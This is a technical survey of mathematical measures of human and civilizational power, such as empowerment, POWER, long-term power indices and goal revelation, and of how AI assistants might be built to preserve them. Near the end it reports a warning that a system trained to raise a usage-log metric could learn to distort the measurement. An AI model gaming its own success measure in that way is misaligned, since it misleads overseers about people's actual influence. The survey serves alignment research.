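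A modeller could include only groups that have a procedure for deciding together, such as households, companies, cities and countries. This would make the calculation much smaller and fit the idea that a group needs such a procedure to act as an agent. But the list of recognised groups would then affect the score as much as the list of world states does. If it included governments but not trade unions, banning unions would lower a civilization's score only by what each member lost individually.

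## Horizons of centuries and longer

The population index describes people's power at a single moment, but decisions about constitutions or the climate take effect over centuries. To count those effects, a modeller has to decide how far ahead to look and how much weight to give each year. Empowerment requires choosing a number of steps, a choice Turner and colleagues call arbitrary. POWER and the index use discount factors instead.

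### Where every state scores the same

A person in a corridor of 100 cells can move one cell left, move one cell right or stay put at each step, and nothing is random. Her empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells she could be in at the end of the horizon.

| Steps ahead | From an end cell | From a middle cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 3.46 bits | 4.39 bits |
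| 50 | 5.67 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 99 or more | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits |

In a row of 100 cells, a person who can step either way or wait has more empowerment in the middle than at the end if the horizon is short. With 99 steps she can reach every cell from any starting point, so every cell has the same empowerment, log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The same happens at long enough horizons in any finite, noiseless world where people can get from every state to every other and can also wait.

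If an agent can't stay in place, its empowerment may never settle as the horizon grows. Suppose a traveller starts at a crossroads where four two-way roads each lead to a different town, and she must move at every step. After an odd number of steps she can be in any of the four towns, so her empowerment is 2 bits. After an even number she is always back at the crossroads, so it is 0. Turner and colleagues use a similar world to show that empowerment may not converge.

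Saturation can be useful, because whatever still lowers the score at a very long horizon must be permanent. If a war traps a civilization in 25 of its 100 states, its empowerment is 4.64 bits at every long horizon. A recession that people can recover from within a decade does not affect the score a century ahead, but neither does a recoverable tyranny that lasts 90 years, so short horizons are still needed.

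### Noise and the chance to correct it

Now suppose a society has a lever with two positions. At each step people can flip it or leave it alone, and it then slips to the other position with a probability of 1 per cent. If they decide in advance when to flip it, the slips accumulate. After n steps the lever is in the wrong position with probability pₙ, and the society's empowerment is

$$1-h(p_n),\qquad p_n=\frac{1-0.98^n}{2},$$

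where h is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event. This comes to 0.92 bits after 1 step, 0.56 after 10 and 0.013 after 100. From there it halves about every 17 steps.

If people can instead look at the lever before each step and flip it back when it has slipped, only a slip at the last step matters. Their empowerment is then 0.92 bits after one step and still 0.92 after 10,000. The advance plan fails because the result of a flip depends on the lever's current position. If people could set the lever to a chosen position regardless of its current one, a fixed plan ending with that action would also give them 0.92 bits. So noise mainly erases the influence of early actions, unless somebody maintains their results.

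Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that most existing empowerment calculations were open-loop, meaning that they considered only plans fixed in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) shows how this can mislead an agent that seeks high empowerment. In its noisy grid world, an agent that follows a fixed plan in the open centre is more likely to be reset the longer the plan is. The open-loop score therefore falls with plan length and is highest inside a narrow corridor. An agent that can react to events does better in the centre, where its score grows with plan length. The paper advises against using open-loop plans even to measure empowerment. For a civilization, the open-loop score at long horizons would favour retreating to whatever is most predictable.

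Mistakes in irreversible acts have to be caught beforehand. Heitzig and Potham calculate how often an AI assistant should ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order. In their example, the person picks the wrong option one time in ten, and the process starts again whenever a confirmation fails. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, asking once is best. It raises the person's ability to get what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, and the delay from asking a second time would outweigh the benefit of fewer mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.999, asking twice is best. By the same reasoning, a patient society should want more rounds of approval before an irreversible decision than a hurried one.

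### Influence and reaction

Influence is harder to define when people can react to the world, because their actions can then carry information about it without affecting it. Suppose it rains each day independently with probability one half, and a woman carries an umbrella exactly when it rained the day before. She has no influence over the weather, but over ten days her umbrella record and the weather record share 9 bits of mutual information, because from the second day onwards, whether she carries an umbrella reveals the previous day's weather.

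Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990 and which closed-loop empowerment uses, does not count such reactions. The umbrella on day 5 adds no information about that day's rain beyond what the earlier weather record gives. The same holds for every other day, so the directed information from umbrella to weather is zero.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* explains why closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment. Closed-loop empowerment also allows fixed plans, and for a fixed plan directed information equals mutual information. The path includes the endpoint, so measuring information about the whole path gives a value at least as high as measuring it about the endpoint alone. The paper follows Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, who in 2025 published a version of empowerment that accounts for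 feedback, called process empowerment.

Scoring the whole path doesn't show whether a society could hold the lever in one position for a century. The lever gives 0.92 bits per step, or 92 bits over a hundred steps. A fixed plan gives the same total, because an observer who sees the whole path knows where the lever was before each flip. A modeller who cares about holding the lever in place should score the endpoint and let people correct slips along the way.

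### How much a distant year counts

A discount factor avoids a sharp cut-off, but it can have nearly the same effect. With a factor of 0.97 a year, year 100 counts about 5 per cent as much as the present, and year 1,000 counts about six parts in 100 trillion as much. Half of the total weight falls in the first 23 years.

Suppose one course of action gives people a value of 0.80 a year for 200 years and then 0.50 a year forever, while another gives them 0.79 a year forever. At a discount factor of 0.97, the first course has a discounted average of 0.799 and scores higher, although it is worse in every year after the 200th. A factor of 0.97 would make sense if the world had a 3 per cent chance of ending each year, but then it would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving a century. The modeller can choose a factor closer to 1. At 0.997, year 1,000 has 5 per cent of the weight of the first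 year.

Turner and colleagues show that as the discount factor approaches 1, only the long-run average reward counts towards POWER, so it depends only on the share of time that the agent eventually spends in each state under each policy. In the corridor, a person can walk to the best of 100 cells and stay there, so her POWER approaches 100/101 = 0.990 wherever she starts. The traveller who has to keep moving between the crossroads and the towns spends half of her time in her favourite town and half at the crossroads. Her POWER therefore approaches (0.80 + 0.50)/2 = 0.65, whereas her empowerment alternates between 2 bits and 0.

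POWER saturates for the same reason as empowerment. Turner and colleagues prove that if people can move between two states in one step, with certainty, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. This bound is 0.03 at γ = 0.97 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

With a discount factor of 1, POWER does not rise because of a golden age that people could reach once but not keep or return to, and it does not fall because of a thousand-year dark age that eventually ends. In the "lake" on Heitzig and colleagues' map, people must choose between managing the world forever and passing through a bad period to reach a shelter. The length of the bad period would not matter in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, a bad period of a few centuries would outweigh almost any shelter beyond it.

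### Combining power over time

To score whole histories, Heitzig and Potham combine the values of their index P at every moment:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

Here γᵣ is the AI system's discount factor, η (eta) sets how strongly the formula penalises power that is uneven over time, and ρ (rho) sets how strongly it penalises uncertainty. The examples below use η = ρ = 1.

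Heitzig and Potham derive discounting from an impatience axiom, which requires that moving power to an earlier period raise the score. If people have 9 bits in one period and 10 in the next, swapping the two must raise the score. They also require that adding the same opening period to two histories not change which is better. Together, these requirements give each period a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. The other axioms still allow three formulas: a plain discounted sum, one that rewards uneven histories and one that penalises them. Heitzig and Potham choose the third because they want the AI system to keep power steady.

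An axiom of impatience, which discounts the future, is reasonable for an assistant with a few users, because they may move away or change their minds. For a civilization, it gives the people alive now priority over their descendants. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, people 30 years from now count about 40 per cent as much as people today.

The formula makes the system give the future more weight than plain discounting would. The table shows how much the score falls if the index drops by 10 bits in a given year and never recovers, at a discount factor of 0.97.

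| Year of the permanent loss | Fall in the plain discounted average | Fall in Heitzig and Potham's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 100 | 0.48 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 0.023 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 0.000002 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A loss of Δ bits in year t lowers the score by log₂(1 + γᵗ(2^Δ − 1)), because each year after the loss adds 2^Δ times as much to the sum as it would have without the loss. Discounting takes about 23 years per bit lost to cancel that factor, so a 10-bit loss matters if it happens within about 228 years. For later losses, the effect shrinks at about the discount rate.

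Heitzig and Potham nevertheless argue that their AI system would have a reason to avoid disempowering people in the far future. The system scores each option by the logarithm of a sum and compares options by the difference between their scores. If a delay multiplies two options' sums by the same tiny factor, it subtracts the same amount from both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. Options with sums of 1 and 1/1,024 differ by 10 bits, and would still do so after a thousand years of discounting. If the system compared the discounted sums directly, the difference would almost vanish.

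This works only if nothing else enters the sum in the meantime. But people live through the intervening years, which add the same terms to the sum for both options. The figures in the table include these terms, so the loss in year 1,000 disappears. To protect the far future, a modeller would have to set γᵣ extremely close to 1.

The formula treats uncertainty much as it treats a bad period. A coin toss between a history that scores 10 and one that scores 0 scores 1, far below the average of 5. A one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 0 lowers a score of 10 to 8.98. This fits the view that people should not gamble with everyone's power, even at good odds.

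But the formula also repeats the index's problem with population size. Every additional year adds a positive amount to the sum, so a longer history scores lower. If the index is 10 every year, a civilization that lasts forever scores 4.9. If it dies out after ten years and the dead drop out of the calculation, it scores 6.9. If the dead stay in the calculation, the index falls to 0 and stays there, which lowers the score to −4.6, so survival scores higher again.

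### The people who act first

These measures treat a civilization as a single persistent agent, but the people who make a decision are not the people who live with it centuries later. Suppose a civilization could end up in any of eight lasting outcomes, and a generation of successors follows a generation of founders. If the founders can fix one outcome for good, they have 3 bits of empowerment over it and their successors have 0. If the founders cannot fix anything and the successors choose, these values are reversed. Treated as one agent, the civilization has 3 bits in both cases.

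The chain rule for information explains why. The bits that both generations write into the final outcome are the founders' bits plus whatever the successors can add once the founders have chosen:

$$I(A_1,A_2;\,S)=I(A_1;\,S)+I(A_2;\,S\mid A_1).$$

The total can't exceed log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however the generations divide it, so the more one generation decides irreversibly, the less later generations can decide. If a civilization had a million possible final outcomes and 40 generations shared the choice equally, each would have about half a bit.

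Separating the generations requires measuring whose actions affect whose lives. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) supplies a suitable measure, generalised directed information, which runs from one chosen period to another, whether or not the two overlap. A modeller can use it to calculate how much the founders' actions during their own years determine conditions in the successors' years. The table gives the results in bits for four arrangements.

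| Arrangement | Founders over their own years | Founders over later years | Successors over later years | One agent, final outcome | One agent, whole path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders fix the outcome for good | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Founders pick one of two groups of four, successors pick within it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Founders leave the whole choice to successors | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
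| Founders choose for themselves, successors can replace the choice | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Scoring the whole path selects the last arrangement, which lets both generations choose for themselves. Forethought's proposal to make new global institutions explicitly temporary aims at this arrangement. But only the separate columns, not the path score, distinguish a civilization whose founders fix everything from one whose founders leave everything open.

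The 0 in the last row assumes that the modeller cannot predict what the successors will do. If successors tend to keep whatever they inherit, the founders influence later years without their successors losing any bits. Founders could also raise their children to want one particular outcome. The children would still have 3 bits, because empowerment measures what people could choose. None of these columns therefore measures influence over what later people want.

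Heitzig and Potham combine people's power at each moment before they combine moments, partly because this lets them reason about the balance of power between generations. Putting each generation's bits over its own years into their formula, with a gap of 30 years at 0.97, gives these scores:

- 2.5 if the founders choose for themselves and the successors can replace the choice.
- 0.9 if the founders fix the outcome for good.
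- −0.1 if the founders leave the whole choice to their successors.

Without discounting, fixing the outcome and leaving it open would both score −0.2. The impatience axiom breaks the tie in favour of the generation that acts first. If revisable choices are impossible, an AI system with this objective would help the founders fix the outcome.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using power as a constraint instead of as something to maximise. The AI system could take an action only if the expected future were at least as good as one in which everyone's aggregate power stayed at the current generation's level. With ρ = 1, an action is allowed if the next state s′ satisfies

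$$\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]\le \frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

If the founders have 3 bits and fix the outcome so that every later generation has 0, the left side is eight times as large as the right, and the constraint forbids the action. The constraint is much weaker for late losses. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, the system could accept a permanent 10-bit loss in year 1,000 in exchange for gaining about a ten-billionth of a bit in every year until then. A stricter rule would require every later generation to have at least as much power as the present one. This would prevent late losses too, but it would also rule out a permanent ban on a terrible weapon, unless the ban gave later people other options worth as many bits.

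Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative in which the modeller scores each person's whole life first and then combines people. The order matters when people take turns. Suppose that in one case Ann has 3 bits this year and 0 next year, while Ben has 0 and then 3, and in another Ann has 3 bits in both years and Ben has none. The standard order, which combines people at each moment first, gives both cases the same score if we ignore discounting, because in each year one person has 3 bits and the other has none. If the modeller scores lives first and sets the penalty for inequality between people at ξ = 2, taking turns scores −1.3 and Ann's permanent advantage scores −2.0. The standard order can therefore miss the benefit of rotating power, which is a major purpose of regular elections.

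### The longest horizon

Physics limits what a civilization can reach, even over the longest horizons. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) distinguishes four regions of space by what people could see or influence. The observable universe is what we can see now. The eventually observable universe is what we could see from here by waiting, and the ultimately observable universe is what we could see by travelling as well. The affectable universe is what we could still influence. Because space is expanding, we can never affect 95 per cent of the galaxies we can now observe. The affectable universe still contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars.

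The affectable region is shrinking, so a civilization that does nothing for a year permanently loses some states it could have reached. The saturation seen in the corridor, where everybody can eventually get everywhere, cannot happen on this scale.

The loss is slow, however. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates it at about one part in five billion a year, and argues that this relative loss is what matters, so there is no need to rush. At that rate, about four of 20 billion galaxies are lost each year, and a thousand-year delay would lose one part in five million. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies people can reach, spending a thousand years on a decision is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a permanent catastrophe by more than one in five million. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, the delay would not be worthwhile, because it would destroy practically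 all of the value.

Measuring in bits also makes the relative loss the natural figure. Suppose a civilization could make one yes-or-no decision for each star it can reach. It would have about 10²¹ bits, and a year's delay would lose it about 200 billion of them, or one part in five billion. Each lost bit halves the number of possible futures, so the number of reachable futures would fall by a factor of 2 to the power of 200 billion every year. Someone who counted futures instead of bits would conclude that nothing could justify any delay.

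The expansion of space also limits correction. On a map that stretches with the universe, a signal sent today at the speed of light can never travel more than about 16 billion light-years. The outward and return journeys have to share that distance, so a reply can come only from within about 8 billion light-years. A sphere of half the radius has one eighth of the volume, so if galaxies are spread evenly, people on Earth could influence about 17.5 billion of the 20 billion galaxies within reach but never hear back from them. They could send instructions there only as a fixed plan. Settlers who arrived could still correct mistakes themselves, provided the senders had left them the choice.

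## Computing the measures, and the estimates that exist for humanity

The worlds scored so far were either small or so symmetric that one formula covered 8 billion people. To score a large world without that symmetry, a computer needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and joint action. It also needs a list of the joint actions and a method for finding the best choice, which is a set of action probabilities for empowerment and a policy for POWER and reachability. The transition model for the traveller's crossroads is a table of only 100 probabilities, covering five states, four actions and five possible next states.

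### Empowerment by repeated adjustment

The standard way to find a channel's capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts with any probabilities p(a) for the actions, such as equal ones, and then repeats three steps:

- Work out how often each outcome would occur: q(s) = Σₐ p(a) P(s | a).
- Measure in bits how much each action's outcomes differ from that mixture: D(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) log₂ [P(s | a)/q(s)].
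- Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power of D(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

At the crossroads where the road to D ends in A half the time, a traveller who chooses among the roads with equal probability ends up in A with probability 3/8, in B and C with probability 1/4 each, and in D with probability 1/8. D(a) is 2 bits for the roads to B and C, 1.42 for the road to A and 1.21 for the unreliable road to D. The algorithm therefore raises the probabilities of choosing the roads to B and C to 0.31 each, and lowers those of the roads to A and D to 0.21 and 0.18. This round raises the information from 1.656 bits to 1.699, and further rounds bring it to the capacity of 1.700. Capacity never exceeds the largest D(a), so the user can stop when the information is close enough to that value.

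Each round of the algorithm reads the whole table, and empowerment over several steps needs a row for every sequence of actions. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig ran the algorithm on tables of up to twelve actions by eight outcomes, looking one step ahead. In their main run, with eight actions and five outcomes, they scored 50,000 states to about seven decimal places.

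### Individual power by working backwards

Computing individual power requires no search over probabilities, because the measure takes a model of how people behave as given. The computation starts at the final states and works backwards, a method called backward induction. Suppose the traveller passes two junctions. She turns left or right at the first, and each way leads to a second junction with two towns beyond it. She takes the wrong turning one time in ten, and there is no penalty for delay.

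Her capability for reaching town A is 1 in A and 0 in the other towns. One step earlier, it is 0.9 at the junction that leads to A and 0 at the other. At the start it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the same is true for each of the other three towns. With ζ = 2, her individual power is therefore log₂(4 × 0.81²) = 1.39 bits at the start and log₂(2 × 0.9²) = 0.70 bits at either of the later junctions.

This works only if the world never returns to an earlier state, as Heitzig and Potham (2026) assume. Otherwise the equations can have several solutions. Heitzig and Potham (2025) give the example of a person who can stay where she is and keep receiving a reward, or leave permanently for a place without one. She is not very good at telling better options from worse ones. If she expects to leave by mistake before long, staying looks only slightly better than leaving, so she often leaves, as she expected.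 If she expects to keep staying, staying looks much better, and she usually stays. At one setting, the equations have three solutions, in which she stays with a probability of 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72.

A modeller can remove such loops by including the date in the state, because dates never repeat. The number of states then grows with the horizon.

### Tables that nobody could store

If 8 billion people each make one yes-or-no choice, the table of their joint choices needs 2 to the power of 8 billion rows for a single step, and two steps would double the exponent. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, about as many as the rows needed for one step with 266 people.

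The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kittel and colleagues described the planet with three variables, and dividing each into 100 levels gives a million states, which is manageable. Ten variables divided the same way would give 10²⁰ states.

Symmetry can make a calculation of this kind feasible. In the vote where only the total matters, the 2 to the power of 8 billion joint actions have only 8 billion and one different effects, which is why its coordinated capacity took one line to work out. The size of the problem therefore depends on how many different effects people's actions have. But a modeller has to know how the world works to group actions by effect, and few parts of a society are as simple as a count of votes.

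Measures that score one person at a time don't need the joint table if the modeller can simulate everybody else. Heitzig and Potham's formulas consist mostly of averages and sums, which a computer can estimate by sampling people, goals and courses of events. If everyone had 1,000 possible goals, there would still be 8 trillion capabilities to estimate for each state of the world. Heitzig and Potham suggest training a single neural network to estimate a capability from a description of the person and the goal, but they report no results from such a network.

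### Approximations, and how far researchers have taken them

Shah and colleagues scored 125 agents with a linear approximation that is accurate only near the future that would follow if nobody acted, so it is a poor guide to revolutions and inventions.

A program can also learn an estimate from experience. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat empowerment as the number of skills that an agent can carry out from its present state, so an agent that seeks empowerment looks for states from which it can use many skills. They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, where the agent built a house. They note that most earlier work on empowerment used worlds small enough to list in a table. An agent that counts its skills will miss any option it has not yet learned to use, so a low count may result from poor learning rather than a restrictive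 world.

Some shortcuts change what the score measures. Heitzig and Potham describe one from Du and colleagues (2020), who trained an assistant to increase the variety of states that a person would reach by acting at random. At the crossroads where every road ends in a random town, a traveller who picks roads at random reaches as wide a variety of towns as with four reliable roads, but has no control over which town they reach.

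Heitzig and Potham's learning algorithm has two phases. In the first, it learns how each person would act for each possible goal, assuming that the AI system will do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. This gives the system a reason to make promises, because people can then plan around them. In the second, it keeps people's behaviour fixed and learns both the system's policy and how well people would attain their goals under that policy. Each depends on the other, and Heitzig and Potham are unsure that the second phase will always converge. They ran the algorithm only in tabular form, for one person and one robot on a small grid, in the experiment where the robot fetched a key and opened a door.

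The table gives the largest setting in which each group of researchers ran its method.

| Researchers | Method | Estimates | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruiz-Serra and colleagues | Blahut–Arimoto | Empowerment | One person, twelve actions, eight outcomes |
| Shah and colleagues | Linear approximation | Each member's empowerment | 125 simulated agents |
| Ji and colleagues | Learned skills | Empowerment | One agent in a survival game |
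| Harris | Learning for many pairs of goals | POWER | Two agents, 961 combinations of positions |
| Heitzig and Potham | Two-phase learning | Long-term human power | One person and one robot on a small grid |
| Kittel and colleagues | Coarse model | Reachable regions | The planet in three variables, with one decision-maker |

The only model here that covers the whole planet has one decision-maker, and the largest group modeled has 125 members. One compromise is to model the world as a few blocs. Five blocs with ten options each have 100,000 joint actions, which an ordinary computer can handle.

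The result then depends on how the modeller draws the blocs. Suppose ten blocs of 800 million people each vote yes or no as a unit, and only the total matters. There are 11 possible totals, so the coordinated capacity is 3.46 bits, compared with 32.9 bits for 8 billion people voting separately. If the modeller redraws the blocs with slightly different sizes, so that every combination of yes votes gives a different total, there are 1,024 possible totals and the capacity nearly triples to 10 bits.

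Heitzig and Potham propose keeping a separate detailed model for each group and joining the models only when the groups interact. If two AI systems serving different populations had to make a decision that affects both, they would model only the next step jointly and use their separate models for everything after it. Heitzig and Potham roughly estimate that the error grows at worst like k^(η−1) for k groups, where η is the penalty on uneven power over time. At η = 1.1, the value in their simulation, going from one group to 200 would multiply the error by at most about 200^0.1 = 1.7. They have not tested the scheme, which assumes that the groups rarely interact and so suits distant villages much better than trading nations.

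### Do the measures agree?

If all the measures ranked situations in the same order, a modeller could compute whichever was cheapest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare them by way of a quantity they call goal revelation, which is how many bits someone who watches what happens learns about the goal a person was pursuing. Let G be her goal, drawn with equal probability from N candidates, let A be her actions and ξ the whole path of states. They prove that

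$$B\;\le\; I(G;\xi)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi)\;\le\; E,$$

where the arrow marks directed information, E is closed-loop empowerment, and B is a floor computed from individual power I:

$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1),\qquad e=1-\frac{2^{I}}{N}.$$

If e is above (N − 1)/N, B is 0. Each inequality has a simple reason. If the person attains her goals reliably, an observer who guesses that she wanted whichever goal came true is usually right, and Fano's inequality converts the observer's error rate into a minimum amount of information. Her goal affects the world only through her actions, so the path cannot reveal more about the goal than her actions put into it. Empowerment is the maximum of that information over a set of behaviours that includes hers, so it is at least as large.

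If the traveller at the crossroads with the unreliable road always takes the road meant for her goal, the four quantities are as follows (with ζ = 1).

| Quantity | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Floor from individual power | 1.26 |
| Goal revelation | 1.66 |
| Directed information from her actions | 1.66 |
| Empowerment | 1.70 |

The chain starts from the floor rather than from individual power, which is log₂ 3.5 = 1.81 bits here and so exceeds her empowerment. The proof also requires that no path satisfies two goals and that everyone sees the full state.

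A high value at one point in the chain does not guarantee a high value further down. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that must choose between two interfaces for a person who wants to enter one of four rooms. One interface lets her flip any of seven switches that nobody cares about, but keeps the rooms shut. At each of three steps, she can flip one switch or wait, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface freezes the switches and opens the rooms. She can enter one of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay out, which gives 13 possible paths and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

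An assistant that maximises her empowerment therefore gives her the switches, although she then attains none of her goals. Scoring only the final state still favours the switches, with 6 bits against 2.32 for the rooms. Adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large. Similarly, people's empowerment could rise as they gained the ability to customise thousands of details of the things they buy, even while they lost all control over their laws. The switch example does depend on the list of goals, because the switches would count if someone cared about them.

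The other failure occurs when someone rewires an interface. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the one she pursues nine times in ten and otherwise fails in the same way whatever her goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, and the floor is 0.53. If the wires are swapped so that each goal's button delivers the other goal's outcome, she never gets what she wants, and the floor falls to 0. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer her goal. Empowerment does not change either, because it ignores which outcome she wanted. A country that counted every ballot accurately and then enacted the losing option would have the same problem. The harm lasts only until people learn about the swap and press the other button, so a score based on attainment needs an accurate model of what people know.

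Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how often the measures agree when neither failure is possible. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which the person picks whichever of eight actions is most likely to produce the outcome she wants. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The best state was the same for empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of the environments, and for goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent.

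Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest floor also scored better on goal revelation than 96 per cent of the states in its environment. The agreement weakened in larger worlds, where the rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. It is unclear how far it would fall in a world the size of ours.

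These results concern one person and one assistant, and the chain does not yet cover several people with different goals who share one path of events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call their result the base case for that extension. They also disclose that Claude, an AI model, carried out the derivations and wrote the code, and that they had other AI instances check the mathematics, so an independent check of the proofs would be useful.

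### A floor from records of use

Most of these quantities need a model of what people would do if they had other goals, and no record of what they did can supply that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor that needs only two averages from the logs of a system in use. P is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and K is how many of the N candidate goals a session satisfies on average, whether or not anyone intended it. Chance alone would satisfy a given goal at the rate q = K/N, and

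$$I(G;\xi)\;\ge\; P\log_2\frac{P}{q}+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-q}.$$

Suppose there are 100 candidate goals, a typical session satisfies five of them, and people achieve the goal they are pursuing 60 per cent of the time. The floor is then 1.65 bits. If their success rate falls to 30 per cent, the floor drops to 0.47 bits, which could serve as a warning that people are losing influence.

A random sample of 10,000 sessions would give the success rate to within about one percentage point, whether the system had a million users or 8 billion. But somebody has to find out what each person was trying to do, and the result depends on the list of goals. The floor also rises if people attain their goals less often than chance would predict, as with the swapped wires, so anyone using it has to check whether the success rate is above or below chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system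 to raise the number, because the system could learn to distort the measurement.

### Four hundred gigabits a second

In February 2025 a forum user called benwr estimated humanity's capacity to influence the world at 400 gigabits a second, allowing at most 50 bits a second for each of 8 billion people. This is the closed-loop empowerment bound of log₂|𝒜| bits per step, with all of humanity as the agent. It assumes that each person can choose among up to 2⁵⁰ distinguishable actions every second.

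The figure greatly overestimates influence because it counts everything people express, not just what affects the future. Most conversations change little outside the room. In the vote where only the total matters, the choices contain 8 billion bits, but the total contains only 17.5.

Soares objected that the figure could also be too low, because one press of a button can start an agent that goes on acting for you. The person supplies only a few bits, and the agent can then sign contracts or build factories for years without further input. On this view, the speed at which people can talk and type doesn't limit how much they can change.

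The objection is right that the figure does not limit the size of people's effects, but the figure still limits how many futures they can choose among. Someone who can start either of two agents makes a one-bit choice, whatever the agents go on to do. The agent's later decisions depend on its design and on what it finds. They add to the person's choice only if she chose the design or answers the agent's questions, and both use up more of her 50 bits a second.

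Making a separate yes-or-no decision for each of the 10²¹ stars that civilization could reach would take all of humanity about 80 years at a combined 400 gigabits a second. With an afternoon's planning, people could instead give machines a short instruction to settle every star, but they would then have chosen among only as many arrangements as there are short instructions.

The limit hardly matters for attaining goals. A person with a million possible goals can name one to an agent in 20 bits, which takes less than half a second at 50 bits a second. After that, her success depends on how capable the agent is and whether it does what she asked. An agent that pursues the wrong goal leaves her empowerment in bits unchanged, as the interface with swapped wires does. If the modeller counts AI systems as members of the civilization, the limit of 400 gigabits a second applies only to the people's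 part, since machines can produce output much faster than people can.

### Twenty terawatts

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, measure humanity's influence in energy instead of information. They define humanity's "will power" as the rate at which people and their machines use energy in the way people want. Its upper limit is humanity's total energy use, about 20 terawatts. They treat the energy used by human bodies alone, about 1 terawatt, as a low estimate of will power. Their own estimate is 4.6 terawatts, which they round up to 5.

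They assumed, without measuring what people want, that 60 per cent of energy use matches people's will in liberal democracies, 30 per cent in electoral democracies, 15 per cent in electoral autocracies and 10 per cent in closed autocracies. For countries without data they used 23 per cent, which they call the average of the categories, although the simple average is 29. They also assumed that each country uses energy in proportion to its population, and that half of the energy people's bodies use matches their will. Doubling the assumed shares would nearly double the answer. Their estimate that their proposed reforms would raise the figure to 8.7 terawatts comes from raising the shares, for example to 85 per cent in liberal democracies.

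Asking people instead would be a huge task. Konya and colleagues imagine every person proposing one statement about the future and then judging everyone's statements, at ten seconds each. If people did nothing else, they would get through 0.04 per cent of the judgements in a year and need more than 30 lifetimes to finish. Asking a sample of people would be much less work, but it would miss wishes that few people share.

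Even with perfect data, will power would not measure how many options people have. If a society has only one possible future and everyone likes it, all its energy use counts toward will power, although its empowerment is 0. A free society whose members disagree about most public spending scores lower. Insulating every house would also reduce will power, because people would need less energy to stay as warm as they wanted. Dividing by total energy use fixes the insulation problem, and Konya and colleagues also define that ratio, which is about a quarter on their figures.

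Will power includes the effects Soares had in mind. Konya and colleagues give the example of a launch button, which turns a finger's small force into a rocket's thrust. If people wanted the launch, will power counts all of the rocket's energy, whereas a measure in bits counts the press as a single yes-or-no choice. But will power counts a terawatt spent heating homes the same as a terawatt spent building machines that will shape the next thousand years.
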